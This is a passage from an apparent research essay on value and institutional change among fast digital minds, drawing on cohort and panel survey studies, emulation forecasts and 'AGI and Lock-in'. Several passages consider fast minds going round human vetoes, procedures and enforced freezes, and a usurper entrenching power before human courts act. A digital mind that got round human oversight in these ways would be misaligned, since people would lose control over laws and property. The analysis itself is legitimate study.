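Procedures also add delays. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. The meeting on Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest the notice rule may be part of the reason. At *s* = 1,000, 15 days is 41 lived years. Fast minds would finish reviewing the evidence long before the meeting, but the notice period exists to give people outside the agency time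 to prepare.

Lawmakers can shorten many of these delays whenever they like, because a majority can change a timetable set by ordinary statute. In 2011 Britain's Parliament fixed its own terms at five years and required a two-thirds majority in the House of Commons to call an early election by motion. When the government failed to get two-thirds in October 2019, it introduced a short bill that set an election date, and Parliament passed it by an ordinary majority within days.

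Consent is harder to speed up. Australia holds a referendum on any constitutional amendment, normally at least two months after Parliament passes it, or 167 lived years at *s* = 1,000. Removing the two-month minimum would save little time, because voters would still need to hear about the proposal and argue over it. They have approved only 8 of the 45 amendments put to them since federation. Where consent has to be informed, human attention limits the number of changes as well as the time each one takes, because voters can approve many proposals on one day but can't think carefully about a thousand of them.

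The economist Tyler Cowen expects AI to be very powerful, but he also expects this kind of limit to slow institutional change. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) predicted that people will have to rebuild nearly all their institutions. He strongly disagreed with acquaintances at AI companies who expect this to take a year or two, because "the human bottlenecks are slow". He seems likely to be right as long as humans do the rebuilding, but a society of digital minds might not need them to.

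### Going round the procedure

Fast minds don't have to wait for a procedure if they can get what they want without it. The mutual fund needed nobody's permission to sell 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. Fast minds could change a great deal through private contracts, software and companies' internal rules without waiting for an election. They could also move abroad. Cowen expects governments to try to protect local jobs from AI, but doubts they can keep out a more productive technology for long when people can use it from another country.

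Emergencies can also let governments get around human schedules. Hitler's government suspended civil liberties the day after the Reichstag fire of 27 February 1933. Twenty-four days after the fire, the German parliament gave the cabinet power to make laws without parliamentary approval. All of this happened at human thinking speed. At *s* = 1,000, a government would have 66 lived years in the same 24 days to use its emergency powers.

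Capoccia and Kelemen observe that the longer a juncture lasts, the more likely it is that constraints on politicians will return. In a mixed society, different constraints would return at different speeds. Rival digital minds might organise against a usurper within hours. A human court might need a month to hear even an urgent case, which at *s* = 1,000 would give the usurper 83 lived years in power. Outside shocks could therefore do more damage even if they came no more often than they do now, because fast minds would live through so much time before human institutions recovered.

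Human schedules therefore slow change reliably only where humans hold a veto, so that fast minds can't go ahead without their agreement. How much a veto slows change depends on its form. Suppose a human committee can review five proposals a day and fast minds submit a thousand. If proposals need approval to take effect, at most five can pass each day. But if they take effect unless someone objects within 15 days, 995 of each day's thousand will become law without being read.

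A veto over new laws is also little use against institutional drift. Humans could block every attempt to repeal a basic income while rising prices or a growing number of claimants made it worthless. Repairing it would then require a new law, passed through the same slow procedure. The first trading halts for single shares took two years to replace, which shows how a slow procedure can work against the people a rule is meant to protect.

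Humans might also give up the veto gradually. A committee with a thousand proposals a day would be tempted to let digital advisers read them, and then to let the advisers approve the routine ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that very capable AI advisers could help people decide well, but that human brains would still limit the pace. That limit disappears if the advisers start making the decisions. A government that insisted on human approval might fall behind rivals that did not, which would give even cautious officials a reason to delegate.

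The automatic pause in Chicago suggests a partial remedy. Humans can't react within milliseconds, but they can write a rule in advance that stops a process at machine speed and keeps it stopped until they have reviewed it. A similar rule could freeze any large transfer of human property, or any change to the voting rolls, until a human court had reviewed it. Fast minds would feel the freeze last for decades or centuries and would have good reason to look for a way around it. The freeze would hold only if humans, or machines that reliably acted for them, still controlled the computers that enforced it.

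## How much human value change comes from generational replacement

If human values change mainly because old people die and young people with different values replace them, the human lifespan limits the pace of value change, however quickly anyone thinks. Lawmakers can't remove this limit the way they can shorten a notice period. Surveys suggest that generational replacement explains a large part of recent value change in the United States, though probably less than some proponents of this explanation claim. The share varies greatly between kinds of value.

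### Cohorts and the arithmetic of turnover

The sociologist Karl Mannheim set out the idea in his 1928 essay *The Problem of Generations*. He thought people form a basic picture of the world in their youth and interpret later events through it. Someone who grew up during a war and someone who grew up in the peace that followed may therefore disagree about the same events for the rest of their lives. Mannheim also thought societies need newcomers, who see established customs without having helped create them.

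The demographer Norman Ryder developed this into a way of studying social change in *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (1965). A cohort is a group of people born at about the same time, who go through the same schools, wars and job markets at the same age. Ryder pointed out that a society can change simply because each new cohort differs from the one it replaces, even if no adult changes their mind. This takes a long time, since only about half of today's American adults were under 18 or not yet born 30 years ago.

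Within-person change happens at the same time, so researchers need a way to separate the two. The usual method comes from the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh, who published it in 1989. It uses surveys that put the same question to a new sample of people every year or two, and fits the equation

attitude = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × survey year + *b*₂ × birth year.

The coefficient *b*₁ measures how much a given cohort shifts per calendar year, and *b*₂ measures how much more approving each cohort is than the one born a year earlier. The change within cohorts is *b*₁ times the number of years between two surveys, and the change due to turnover is *b*₂ times the rise in the population's average birth year.

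Suppose approval of working mothers rises from 40% to 58% over 20 years. Each cohort is 0.6 percentage points more approving than the one born a year earlier, and the average birth year of adults rises by 18 years rather than 20 because people are living longer. Generational replacement then contributes 0.6 × 18 = 10.8 points. Each cohort also becomes 0.36 points more approving every year, which contributes the other 0.36 × 20 = 7.2 points. Generational replacement therefore accounts for 60% of the total change.

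The equation can't show why a cohort's views shifted, because its members have both grown older and lived through the same events as everybody else. If ageing makes people less approving while events make them more approving, the two effects can cancel out, and a cohort that looks stable may contain many people who changed their minds. The method also counts changes in who belongs to a cohort, such as those caused by immigration or the earlier deaths of poorer members, as change within the cohort, even though they aren't changes of mind.

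The contributions of generational turnover and within-person change add up, as independent causes of upheaval do in the hazard model. A large share from turnover therefore describes how human values have changed so far, but doesn't limit how fast within-person change could be.

### Comparing cohorts with years

Stephen Vaisey and Omar Lizardo tested which source of change matters more in *Cultural Fragmentation or Acquired Dispositions?* (2016). They used 164 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), which has interviewed samples of American adults since 1972. The questions cover subjects such as abortion, free speech, women in politics and spending on the environment. For each question, they estimated how much answers varied between survey years and between birth cohorts, after allowing for age. Cohorts mattered more for most questions, especially those about values and morality. They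 mattered less for views of legal and political institutions.

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. In *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, Vaisey (2023) attributes about 85% of the change to cohort replacement.

A figure like that can overstate the role of turnover because it compares variation between cohorts with variation between survey years. The surveys Vaisey and Lizardo used cover 42 years, but the people in them were born over about a century, a range 2.4 times as wide. If approval rose by the same amount with each later birth year as with each later survey year, the variance between cohorts would be nearly six times the variance between survey years, or about 85% of the total. In that case, Firebaugh's method would attribute only about half of the change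 in average approval to turnover, since the average birth year can't rise much faster than one year per year. Turnover may still have caused most of the change on interracial marriage, but a variance share of 85% doesn't mean it caused 85% of the change.

Any such split also needs an assumption that the data can't test, because any two of age, survey year and birth year determine the third. As Vaisey notes, researchers are trying to estimate three effects from only two real variables.

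### Asking the same people again

Panel surveys avoid part of this problem by interviewing the same people several times. Duane Alwin and Jon Krosnick (1991) estimated how stable political attitudes were at different ages, using American election panels from the 1950s and 1970s that questioned people three times over four years. After they corrected for random error in the answers, stability tended to be lowest among the youngest adults. Researchers call this the "impressionable years" pattern, in which opinions change easily in early adulthood and then harden quickly.

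Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested a much wider range of questions. They compared two models of how a person answers the same question over time. In the "active updating" model, new experiences shift the person's previous answer, and the changes last. In the "settled dispositions" model, each person has a fixed leaning, and news or mood can only move their answers away from it temporarily.

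With three interviews, the models make different predictions. If people have fixed leanings, their first and second answers are equally good guides to their third. If some of them have really changed, the second answer is a better guide than the first. Kiley and Vaisey therefore fitted the equation

expected third answer = *α* + *β* × [*φ* × second answer + (1 − *φ*) × first answer].

The weight *φ* is 0.5 if dispositions are settled and moves towards 1 as lasting change becomes more common. The coefficient *β* measures how predictable the answers are. The data were answers to 183 questions on attitudes and behaviour from GSS panels between 2006 and 2014. Each panel followed people for four years.

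Most values of *φ* fell between 0.5 and 0.6. The panels contained no evidence of lasting change on 75 of the questions (about 40%), including many on abortion, civil liberties, race and gender. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that on most questions less than 1% of people make a lasting change in two years.

Their worked example shows how they reach such low figures, and why the figures may be somewhat too low. Of 2,259 people asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape, 257 gave a different answer at the second interview. If all those changes had been temporary or mistaken, about half of the 257, or 129 people, would have repeated the new answer at the third interview. In fact 147 did, and Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 as evidence of lasting change. But some of the 129 could also have changed their minds for good. If 37 of the 257 had done so, and half of the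 other 220 had repeated the new answer by chance, the total would still be 147. That would double the estimate, to 1.6% of the sample.

If 1.6% of people change their minds every two years, and each person changes only once, about 40% will change over 50 years of adult life. Only about 2% of American adults die in two years, so lasting changes of mind could be about as common as deaths, although they affect the average less if people move in both directions. People changed their minds more on this question than on most, so the typical rate is lower.

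Age made less difference than the impressionable-years pattern would suggest. Kiley and Vaisey found a consistent difference between younger and older people on only 22 of the 108 questions with some evidence of lasting change. Younger people changed more on 14 of these, including whether most people can be trusted and whether respondents called themselves liberal or conservative. On those two questions, evidence of lasting change disappeared after age 30. Older people changed more on the other eight, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people have little reason to think about until their own parents are old.

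Lasting change was most common where something in a person's circumstances sustained it. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there, and someone who buys a gun still owns it at the next interview. Changes of party were also more lasting than changes of ideology. Confidence in the executive branch had the highest *φ*, but mainly because the question referred to different people after Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush.

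### What short panels can miss

A second test by the same researchers gave similar results. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) analysed the three GSS panels separately, giving 536 combinations of question and panel. For each, it compared the best of four updating models with the best of two settled models. This method uses all three of each person's answers, whereas the earlier one only predicted the last. A settled model fitted better in 71% of cases and an updating model in 16%, and the rest were too close to call. An updating model fitted better in every panel for only three questions, which asked about reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to bars.

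Neither test measures the share of social change that comes from turnover. Both detect changes in people's positions relative to others, so they can miss a shift that everyone shares. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that the constant *α* in their equation absorbs any movement of the whole population in one direction. Random error in the answers also pulls *φ* towards 0.5.

These weaknesses probably explain why Kiley and Vaisey reached a mistaken conclusion about marijuana. They found only weak evidence that people updated their views on legalization, and inferred that cohort replacement had driven most of the recent change. But support in the GSS rose from about a third of adults in 2006 to about half in 2014, and only roughly 14% of the adults of 2014 had turned 18 since 2006. Even if all of these new adults had favoured legalization, and everyone who died in those years had opposed it, support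 would have reached only about 45% through cohort replacement alone, so some people who were already adults must have changed their minds. In their later test, Vaisey and Kiley did find updating on marijuana in at least one panel.

Four years is also a short time to look for change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, notes that studies with longer panels increasingly find that people's attitudes change after major life events, which conflicts with findings from short panels. Lersch proposes a model that allows for both early imprinting and later adaptation, and applies it to six long-running panels. If important changes tend to follow marriage, parenthood or a new job, a four-year panel will capture only a few of them.

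The panel studies show that adults rarely change position relative to one another on most moral questions within a few years. Someone who is unusually conservative for their age at 40 will probably still be conservative for their age at 44. The whole cohort could still be slowly becoming more liberal, and a shift of a few tenths of a percentage point per year would be very hard to detect over four years.

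### Same-sex marriage

American attitudes to same-sex marriage changed much faster than generations replace one another. In the GSS, support rose from about 11% in 1988 to 46% in 2010 and 68% in 2018. Using a Firebaugh-style decomposition, the sociologist Dawn Michelle Baunach attributed about two-thirds of the change between 1988 and 2006 to people changing their views and one-third to cohort replacement. In *Changing Same-Sex Marriage Attitudes in America from 1988 Through 2010* (2012), she again found that most of the change happened within cohorts.

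A rough check without regression supports her. About 40% of adults in 2010 had been under 18 in 1988. If support among the other 60% had stayed at 11%, nearly all of the younger group would have had to support same-sex marriage to bring the total to 46%, but many of them opposed it.

The panel data show the same thing at the level of individuals. Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change on all six questions about gay rights. They had expected it because Obama and other leading Democrats came out in favour of same-sex marriage while the panels were running, and some Republicans followed. The subject was constantly in the news, so people who had never thought much about it had to take a position, and those who already had one heard new arguments from politicians they trusted.

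Personal contact probably helped too. Gay people are born into families of every religion and political party, so as more of them came out, many opponents of gay rights learned that a son, a sister or a colleague was gay. Few other disputes about values have this feature. White opponents of interracial marriage, for example, could live in segregated neighbourhoods and know nobody affected by the ban.

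Kiley and Vaisey argue that such rapid change has to be uncommon because public attention is scarce. Only a few issues can dominate the news at once, and most beliefs never get enough attention for large numbers of people to reconsider them. If they are right, people's minds are more flexible than they usually appear, and the number of arguments a society can have at once limits change. But opinion about marijuana also moved quickly with a much less prominent campaign, which is a reason not to rely too much on this explanation.

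Fast changes of this sort can also reverse. In Gallup's polls, support for same-sex marriage among Republicans fell from 55% in 2022 to 41% in 2025. Some of the fall may reflect people joining or leaving the party, but three years is too short for generational replacement to account for much of it. Change through generational replacement is harder to reverse because the people who held the old view have died.

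### Replacing members one at a time

Laboratory experiments, unlike surveys, can come close to holding everything else constant while a population turns over. In 1961 Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell published an experiment based on the autokinetic effect, an illusion in which a small, stationary light in a dark room seems to move. People who judge the distance aloud in a group soon agree on a typical figure, which was about four inches in Jacobs and Campbell's set-up.

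Jacobs and Campbell planted confederates in some groups, who claimed that the light was moving 15 or 16 inches. Newcomers partly went along with them. The experimenters then replaced the members one at a time, first the confederates and later the original newcomers. The exaggerated estimates persisted for several replacements after the last confederate left, but they fell quickly towards the natural figure. Jacobs and Campbell thought that each newcomer gave slightly lower estimates than their elders, closer to what the newcomer actually saw, and then passed the lower figure on.

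In *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, MacNeil and Sherif repeated the experiment in the 1970s with less rigid norms. Each group had four teenage boys, three of whom were confederates at the start. Every member made 30 judgments before the next replacement. The confederates' estimates centred on 12 inches in some groups and 18 inches in others. Groups with no confederates settled at just under 5 inches on average.

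| Replacements after the first group without confederates | Average estimate, 12-inch norm | Average estimate, 18-inch norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.2 inches | 15.9 inches |
| 3 | 9.9 inches | 8.2 inches |
| 5 | 8.2 inches | 7.0 inches |
| 7 | 7.3 inches | 6.5 inches |

After three replacements, no one in the group had ever met a confederate, yet the groups that started with the 12-inch norm still gave estimates about twice as high as the natural figure. From the first to the last row of the table, the excess over the natural figure shrank by about 12% per replacement for the 12-inch norm and 23% for the 18-inch norm. At those rates, the 12-inch norm lost half of its excess in about five replacements and the 18-inch norm in fewer than three, compared with the four replacements needed to turn over a whole group. These rates are rough because MacNeil and Sherif ran only two groups in each condition.

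Time passed as people were replaced in these experiments, but time alone is unlikely to have caused the decay. In 1954 John Rohrer and colleagues retested people a year after they had learned a norm about the moving light, and found that they still largely followed it. In MacNeil and Sherif's experiment, only five minutes of rest separated one generation from the next. A few replacements in one day wore down a norm more than a year did when the same people held it, although the two studies used different methods.

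Turnover had this effect only when newcomers had a reason to prefer something else. The natural norm survived eight generations almost unchanged. MacNeil and Sherif also describe a 1971 experiment by Karl Weick and David Gilfillan, in which groups of three had to choose numbers that added up to a target without talking. Groups that had learned a complicated method dropped it for an easier one by the fourth generation, while those that had learned an easy method kept it for all 11 generations, although other methods would have worked just as well.

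Outside the laboratory, new cohorts bring different values when they have grown up with different schools, jobs or dangers. A society whose children all grew up as their parents did could replace its whole population without its values changing much. MacNeil and Sherif also warn that people don't care how far a light moves, so they expect attitudes to politics or religion to last much longer than judgments about the light, perhaps for generations after those attitudes have stopped being useful.

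### When a leader dies

Deaths can also change a community by removing powerful people. A remark attributed to Max Planck holds that science advances one funeral at a time. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by studying what happened to fields in the life sciences after an eminent scientist died early.

The 2015 working paper covers 452 such scientists, who died at the height of their careers. Azoulay and colleagues defined each field by the intellectual links between publications, without using patterns of collaboration. They then compared the fields that had lost a star with control fields. Fields grow and shrink for many reasons, and a before-and-after count would have mixed the effect of the death with those other causes.

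After a star died, the star's collaborators published much less in the field. Articles by everyone else increased, by 8.6% on average in the working paper. Many of these other researchers were new to the field. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their articles were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

The newcomers apparently already had useful ideas but had been reluctant to challenge the star. Azoulay and colleagues found that even after the star's death, outsiders entered only fields where they met less hostility. Intellectual, social and financial barriers kept them out of others, which suggests that a star's surviving allies can keep protecting a field.

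This process differs from the one Mannheim described, because the outsiders were not necessarily younger and nobody's basic outlook had to change. A death mattered because it ended one person's influence over a field. Retirement or a fixed term as head of a laboratory might have had some of the same effect. The average increase was modest, and most research by outsiders was already going on before the star died, so Planck's remark exaggerates.

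The finding suggests that turnover has a second effect on values, which surveys of individual attitudes don't measure. A church or a ruling party may keep an old rule long after most members have stopped believing in it, because the people who believe in it most hold the senior posts. When those people die or retire, the official position can change suddenly, even though members' opinions have been shifting for decades. The effect could be much larger or smaller in churches and parties than in biology.

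### How large the share is

Generational replacement probably accounts for between half and four-fifths of the change in American moral views about race, gender, sexual behaviour and free speech since the 1970s. The upper figure adjusts Vaisey's estimate for interracial marriage only slightly. The lower figure allows for the wide range of birth years in the GSS, which can exaggerate the importance of cohorts, and for slow, shared changes in opinion that panel tests can miss. People seem to settle many of these views before age 18, and for most of them, no later campaign makes adults reconsider.

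Generational replacement accounts for closer to a third of the change on questions that become the subject of a major public campaign, as same-sex marriage did. Its share may be lower still during the decade when the campaign is strongest. The share is small for confidence in government and opinions about public spending, because those respond to who is in power and what they do.

These ranges are judgments based on one country over about fifty years. Schooling expanded greatly in that time and gave successive cohorts very different childhoods, which probably raised the share of change due to turnover. In a society where successive cohorts grow up more alike, turnover would contribute less, and total change might also be slower.

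For most moral values, the share of change that depends on turnover could therefore be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths, depending largely on whether people are arguing about them. People would probably argue a great deal about what digital minds owe to humans, so the share for that question would be towards the lower end of the range.

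## Value change in minds that do not die

Digital minds need not age, and their owners can move them to new machines when the old ones fail, so a society of them might have no generational replacement. It would then lack the source of a third to four-fifths of moral change in the United States. But if its members kept changing their minds as fast per lived year as Americans do, at *s* = 1,000 its moral values would still change some 200 to 670 times faster per calendar year than a human society's.

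This calculation assumes that a person whose values shift steadily over forty years would keep shifting at the same rate for forty thousand years. That can't be true of any single question. For example, American support for same-sex marriage can't rise again by as much as it has since 1988, because it would pass 100%. Whether extra lived time brings extra change depends on how a mind's values change over time, and the results differ greatly between two simple models.

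### Drifting minds and settled minds

In a random walk, a mind's position on some question, such as how much people owe to strangers, shifts a little every lived year, in a direction unrelated to its earlier shifts. Opposite shifts partly cancel, as in the model of users and AI assistants, so the typical distance from the starting position grows only with the square root of the number of lived years. A mind at *s* = 1,000 therefore typically moves about 32 times as far in a calendar year as a human does. It would need a million lived years, or a thousand calendar years, to move 1,000 times as far as a human moves in one year.

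In a mean-reverting process, the mind has a home position. News, moods and arguments push it away, but part of the displacement wears off every year. If *x* is the distance from home,

*x* next year = *ρ* × *x* this year + a random shock,

where *ρ* is the share of the displacement that survives. With *ρ* = 1 nothing wears off, and the process is a random walk. With any smaller value, the typical distance from home stops growing at 1/√(1 − *ρ*²) times the typical shock. For *ρ* = 0.8, an illustrative value, that ceiling is 1.67, and a mind that starts at home comes within 1% of it in ten lived years.

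| Lived years | Calendar time at *s* = 1,000 | Typical distance, random walk | Typical distance, mean reversion (*ρ* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 hours | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 days | 3.2 | 1.66 |
| 50 | 18 days | 7.1 | 1.67 |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 32 | 1.67 |
| 50,000 | 50 years | 224 | 1.67 |

After 50 calendar years, a settled mind at *s* = 1,000 is typically no further from its baseline opinions than a settled human is. Its opinions have fluctuated a thousand times as often, but without lasting drift.

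Human data favour the settled model on most questions, at least over the few years that the panel surveys cover. The best-known longer study also supports it. In the 1930s the psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied women at Bennington College, many of whom came from conservative families and became more liberal as students. Alwin, Cohen and Newcomb reported in *Political Attitudes over the Life Span* (1991) that, nearly fifty years later, the women were still more liberal than others of similar age and education.

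However, a drift too slow to notice in humans could become very large in a fast mind. Suppose that a person's home position itself wanders, typically moving over 50 years by half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely opinions in a population vary. Over a four-year panel it would move by about a seventh of a standard deviation, which is hard to tell from noise. At *s* = 1,000 it would move by a whole standard deviation in 200 lived years, or ten weeks, and by about 16 standard deviations in 50 calendar years if nothing held it back. The surveys show that humans stay settled over a human lifetime, but they can't show whether a mind would stay settled for a thousand years.

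Individual minds can drift a long way in their values without changing their society's values much. If a million minds drift independently, their average moves only about a thousandth as far as a typical mind does, so disagreement grows while the average barely changes. Drift changes a society mainly when a few minds hold power or when shared influences push everyone in the same direction.

A settled ruler can also do lasting damage during an unusual year. For example, a ruler might abolish human property rights only if their opinion strayed four standard deviations from its home position in that direction. If each lived year is an independent draw from a bell curve, the chance of this is about 0.16% over 50 lived years and nearly 80% over 50,000. Real opinions carry over from one year to the next, which lowers the second figure somewhat. Making the ruler wait ten lived years and then confirm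 the decision would remove most of the danger, but a ruler whose home position had moved would still confirm it. At *s* = 1,000, the wait would take less than four days.

### Why adults settle

An emulation starts with the settled habits of the person whose brain it copies. Whether those habits would last depends on what caused them, and psychologists have at least three explanations.

One possible reason people's values settle with age is that their brains become less plastic, meaning less able to change in response to experience. If so, an emulation would keep whatever plasticity the brain had when it was scanned, and engineers might be able to raise it. A thousand-year-old emulation of a student could be as impressionable as the student was. But political attitudes become fairly stable by about thirty, long before most people's reasoning or memory declines noticeably. *Development of Attitude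 Strength Over the Life Cycle* (Visser and Krosnick, 1998) also found that people were most open to changing their attitudes in early and late adulthood and least open in middle age. If ageing brains were the main cause, the oldest people should have been the least open.

Accumulated experience could also make views more rigid with age, even without biological decline. Someone who forms a view by averaging over 20 years of experience gives the next year a weight of about 5%. After a thousand years of experience, the next year has a weight of 0.1%. Running such a mind faster only makes this happen sooner. At *s* = 1,000, the weight of a new year of experience would fall from 5% to 0.1% in one calendar year. Engineers could prevent this by making the mind discount or forget old experience. That would be sensible in a changing world, where old experience is a poor guide, but less so in one that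 had stopped changing. Accumulated experience doesn't explain why older people become more open again either, unless they trust their experience less once their circumstances have changed.

Social position explains the middle-aged peak better. *Social Power and Attitude Strength Over the Life Course* (Eaton, Visser and colleagues, 2009) attributes part of it to power. Middle-aged people hold more of the powerful posts, and people in those posts are expected to be resolute. Friends and family matter too. Bennington graduates who stayed liberal tended to have liberal husbands and friends. If social position keeps adults' values stable, making their brains more plastic would do little by itself to change those values. A minister who kept the same post and allies for a thousand lived years would probably keep much the same values, even with a more plastic brain. A fixed term of office would do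 more to prevent this.

All three causes probably contribute, but they are hard to separate because people's brains age as they gain experience and seniority. Digital minds could make it possible to study each cause separately for the first time. For example, an experimenter could isolate the effect of seniority by running two copies of the same person for a century and promoting only one.

If plasticity becomes adjustable, its effects will depend heavily on who adjusts it. Employers might want flexible trainees and inflexible security guards. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, which summarises a paper by William MacAskill, considers people who adjust themselves. A religious zealot might choose unshakeable faith, and a party loyalist might make their loyalty irrevocable. A flexible mind can fix its values at any later time, but a mind that has done so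 has no wish to undo it. MacAskill isn't very confident that such technologies will arrive, but if they do, a population with adjustable plasticity could become less flexible over time without anyone imposing it.

### Emulations that grow old

Robin Hanson expects emulations to grow rigid even though their hardware does not age. In *The Age of Em* he argues that brains, like other complex adaptive systems, lose flexibility as they adapt to particular environments, so that within a few subjective centuries an emulation can no longer compete with younger ones and has to retire. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, he put the limit at roughly one subjective century. Retirement usually means running at a much slower speed, which costs very little. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, describes a harsher outcome, in which an emulation too inflexible to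 support itself is erased.

This would bring back generations, but their length would be set in subjective years. At *s* = 1,000, a career of 100 subjective years lasts about five calendar weeks. If a human career lasts 45 years, emulations would replace their workforce less than half as often as humans do per subjective year, but 450 times as often per calendar year. With careers of 300 subjective years, they would replace it 150 times as often per calendar year. As ratios, both figures are far closer to the 1,000 of proportional scaling than to the human rate of 1.

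Retirement changes a society's direction only if the retired lose influence. Hanson thinks that one vote per emulation would work badly and that votes weighted by speed might be feasible. A retiree at human speed would then have a thousandth of the vote of a worker at *s* = 1,000. But retirees could keep their property, and *The Age of Em* notes that indefinite lifespans may increase wealth inequality. Very old, very slow shareholders might continue to appoint the managers. Hanson also expects most working emulations to be at least 50 subjective years old and, like older people today, to prefer peace to excitement, so a young and restless generation might never have much influence.

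He expects rigidity by analogy with other complex systems, such as software that becomes harder to modify as it ages. Nobody has observed a mind with 300 years of experience, but experiments on artificial neural networks provide some support for his view. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which required telling two kinds of image apart. Continued training took away much of the networks' ability to learn new tasks, and their accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a much simpler model could achieve.

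The same experiments suggest that the problem may be curable. The networks remained able to learn when a modified training method repeatedly reset a small fraction of their least-used units to random values. But classifying pictures is very different from reconsidering one's politics, and nobody knows whether a similar repair would work on an emulated brain. Hanson assumes that brains will remain so poorly understood that engineers can make only a limited set of tweaks. If one of those tweaks restored plasticity, emulations would not have to retire, and new generations would no longer replace old ones.

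### Longer lives and stagnation

Philosophers have argued for decades about societies with little generational turnover, because medicine might one day slow human ageing. In *The Burden and Blessing of Mortality* (1992), Hans Jonas defended death because it makes room for the young. Like Mannheim, he valued newcomers because they ask questions that their elders stopped asking long ago. A society that abolished death would have to stop having children or run out of space, and Jonas thought it would lose the fresh view that newcomers bring. Francis Fukuyama made a more political version of the argument in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). He thinks people form their basic outlook early and rarely abandon it, so longer lives would slow social change and keep leaders, professors and dictators in place for too long.

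Jonas's argument applies to digital minds only when their population has stopped growing. While an economy of emulations doubles every month, about half of its members could be less than a month old even if nobody died. New hardware would make room for new minds, as death does on a full planet. Once growth ended, the existing minds could hold all the places indefinitely.

The twentieth century also gives some reason to doubt that longer lives bring stagnation. A 20-year-old American could expect to live about 43 more years in 1900 and about 58 more in 2000. Moral views on race, sex and the family changed greatly over that century. But longer lives may have slowed changes that schooling and prosperity were speeding up, so this is weak evidence about the effect of fifteen extra years, and even weaker about thousands.

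Fukuyama's worry about dictators looks less serious in light of one estimate. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, reports an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Most lose power to rivals, revolts or foreign armies before they would die of old age. But a few could last much longer than the average, and the regimes that most worry people are those that have already dealt with rivals and revolts. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom the same report cites, argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Three elderly Soviet leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985, and Mikhail Gorbachev began his reforms after the third death.

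Supporters of life extension reply that societies can arrange turnover without anyone dying. Fixed terms, compulsory retirement and taxes on large fortunes move power to newcomers. If ageing brains cause some of the rigidity, treatments that kept people biologically young might also keep them more open-minded. In *New Methuselahs* (2018), John K. Davis defends developing life extension, weighing social harms such as entrenched power against the extra years people would live. His argument is compatible with Jonas and Fukuyama being right that change would slow down.

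Humans living beside fast minds might welcome slower value change. A pensioner whose income depends on a digital majority has more to fear from the new ideas that majority could develop over a thousand subjective years than from the lack of renewal that worried Jonas. But stagnation would protect that income only if the majority already supported it; otherwise, the pensioner would be permanently without it.

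### Institutions built to stay the same

*AGI and Lock-in* examines whether people could build institutions that keep the same values for millions of years. It lists ageing and death among the past causes of instability, along with foreign intervention, internal revolt and technologies that favour new values. AI could weaken all of them. AI systems need not die, a world government would have no foreign enemies, and an army of loyal AI systems would not mutiny.

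Such an institution would first have to preserve a record of its values. Writing is a poor way to do this, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a technology they never imagined. An institution with digital minds could store whole minds that understood its purpose and run one whenever a case was unclear. Forethought compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain what they meant.

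Random damage to the stored minds would be easy to prevent. If each of three copies has a 1% chance of corrupting an item, and the faults are independent, the majority will be wrong about once in 3,400 cases. With five copies, it will be wrong about once in 100,000. Protecting computation also takes duplicate hardware, but the amount grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. A mind that lived a thousand times as long, and so performed 10²³ operations instead of 10²⁰, would need only about 15% more duplication.

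Learning is a harder problem because error correction can't prevent changes that result from correct processing. Human values shift with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. Finnveden and his coauthors think developers could remove several of these causes from AI systems, but any system that acts in the world has to keep learning about it. If its values are a tangle of habits and intuitions, as human values seem to be, new experience might change them. Its understanding of a concept in its goals, such as democracy, might also shift.

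The main remedy in *AGI and Lock-in* is to give the final say to minds that have learned as little as possible since they were stored. Several copies of a stored mind would hear the evidence in different orders, discuss it and vote. Voting corrects for random differences between the copies, but not for a mistake they all make. Fast societies would make this method harder to use. At *s* = 1,000, a judge stored one calendar year ago would have a thousand lived years of history to catch up on, and learning it might change the judge's values too. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges the general problem. A sufficiently cautious institution could avoid dangerous arguments, or halt philosophy and even technological progress, so that its judges never faced anything new.

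For an institution to keep its values stable, developers would need to know how to give AI systems the intended goals, the institution would need far more military and economic power than anyone else, and its leaders would have to be willing to make sacrifices for stability, possibly by giving up some kinds of inquiry. Finnveden and his coauthors consider their arguments about preserving information and defending against outsiders solid. They are less sure about alignment and drift, where they know of no convincing objection but can't rule out every possible source of change. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

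An institution's aims could still conflict. Suppose an institution is meant to stay in power, obey a human population and leave that population's beliefs alone. If a new technology leads people to want a different government, the institution must give up one of these aims. Norms that protect humans might combine aims in a similar way, so storing the norms perfectly would not settle what to do when humans disagreed with them.

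### How stable could a group be?

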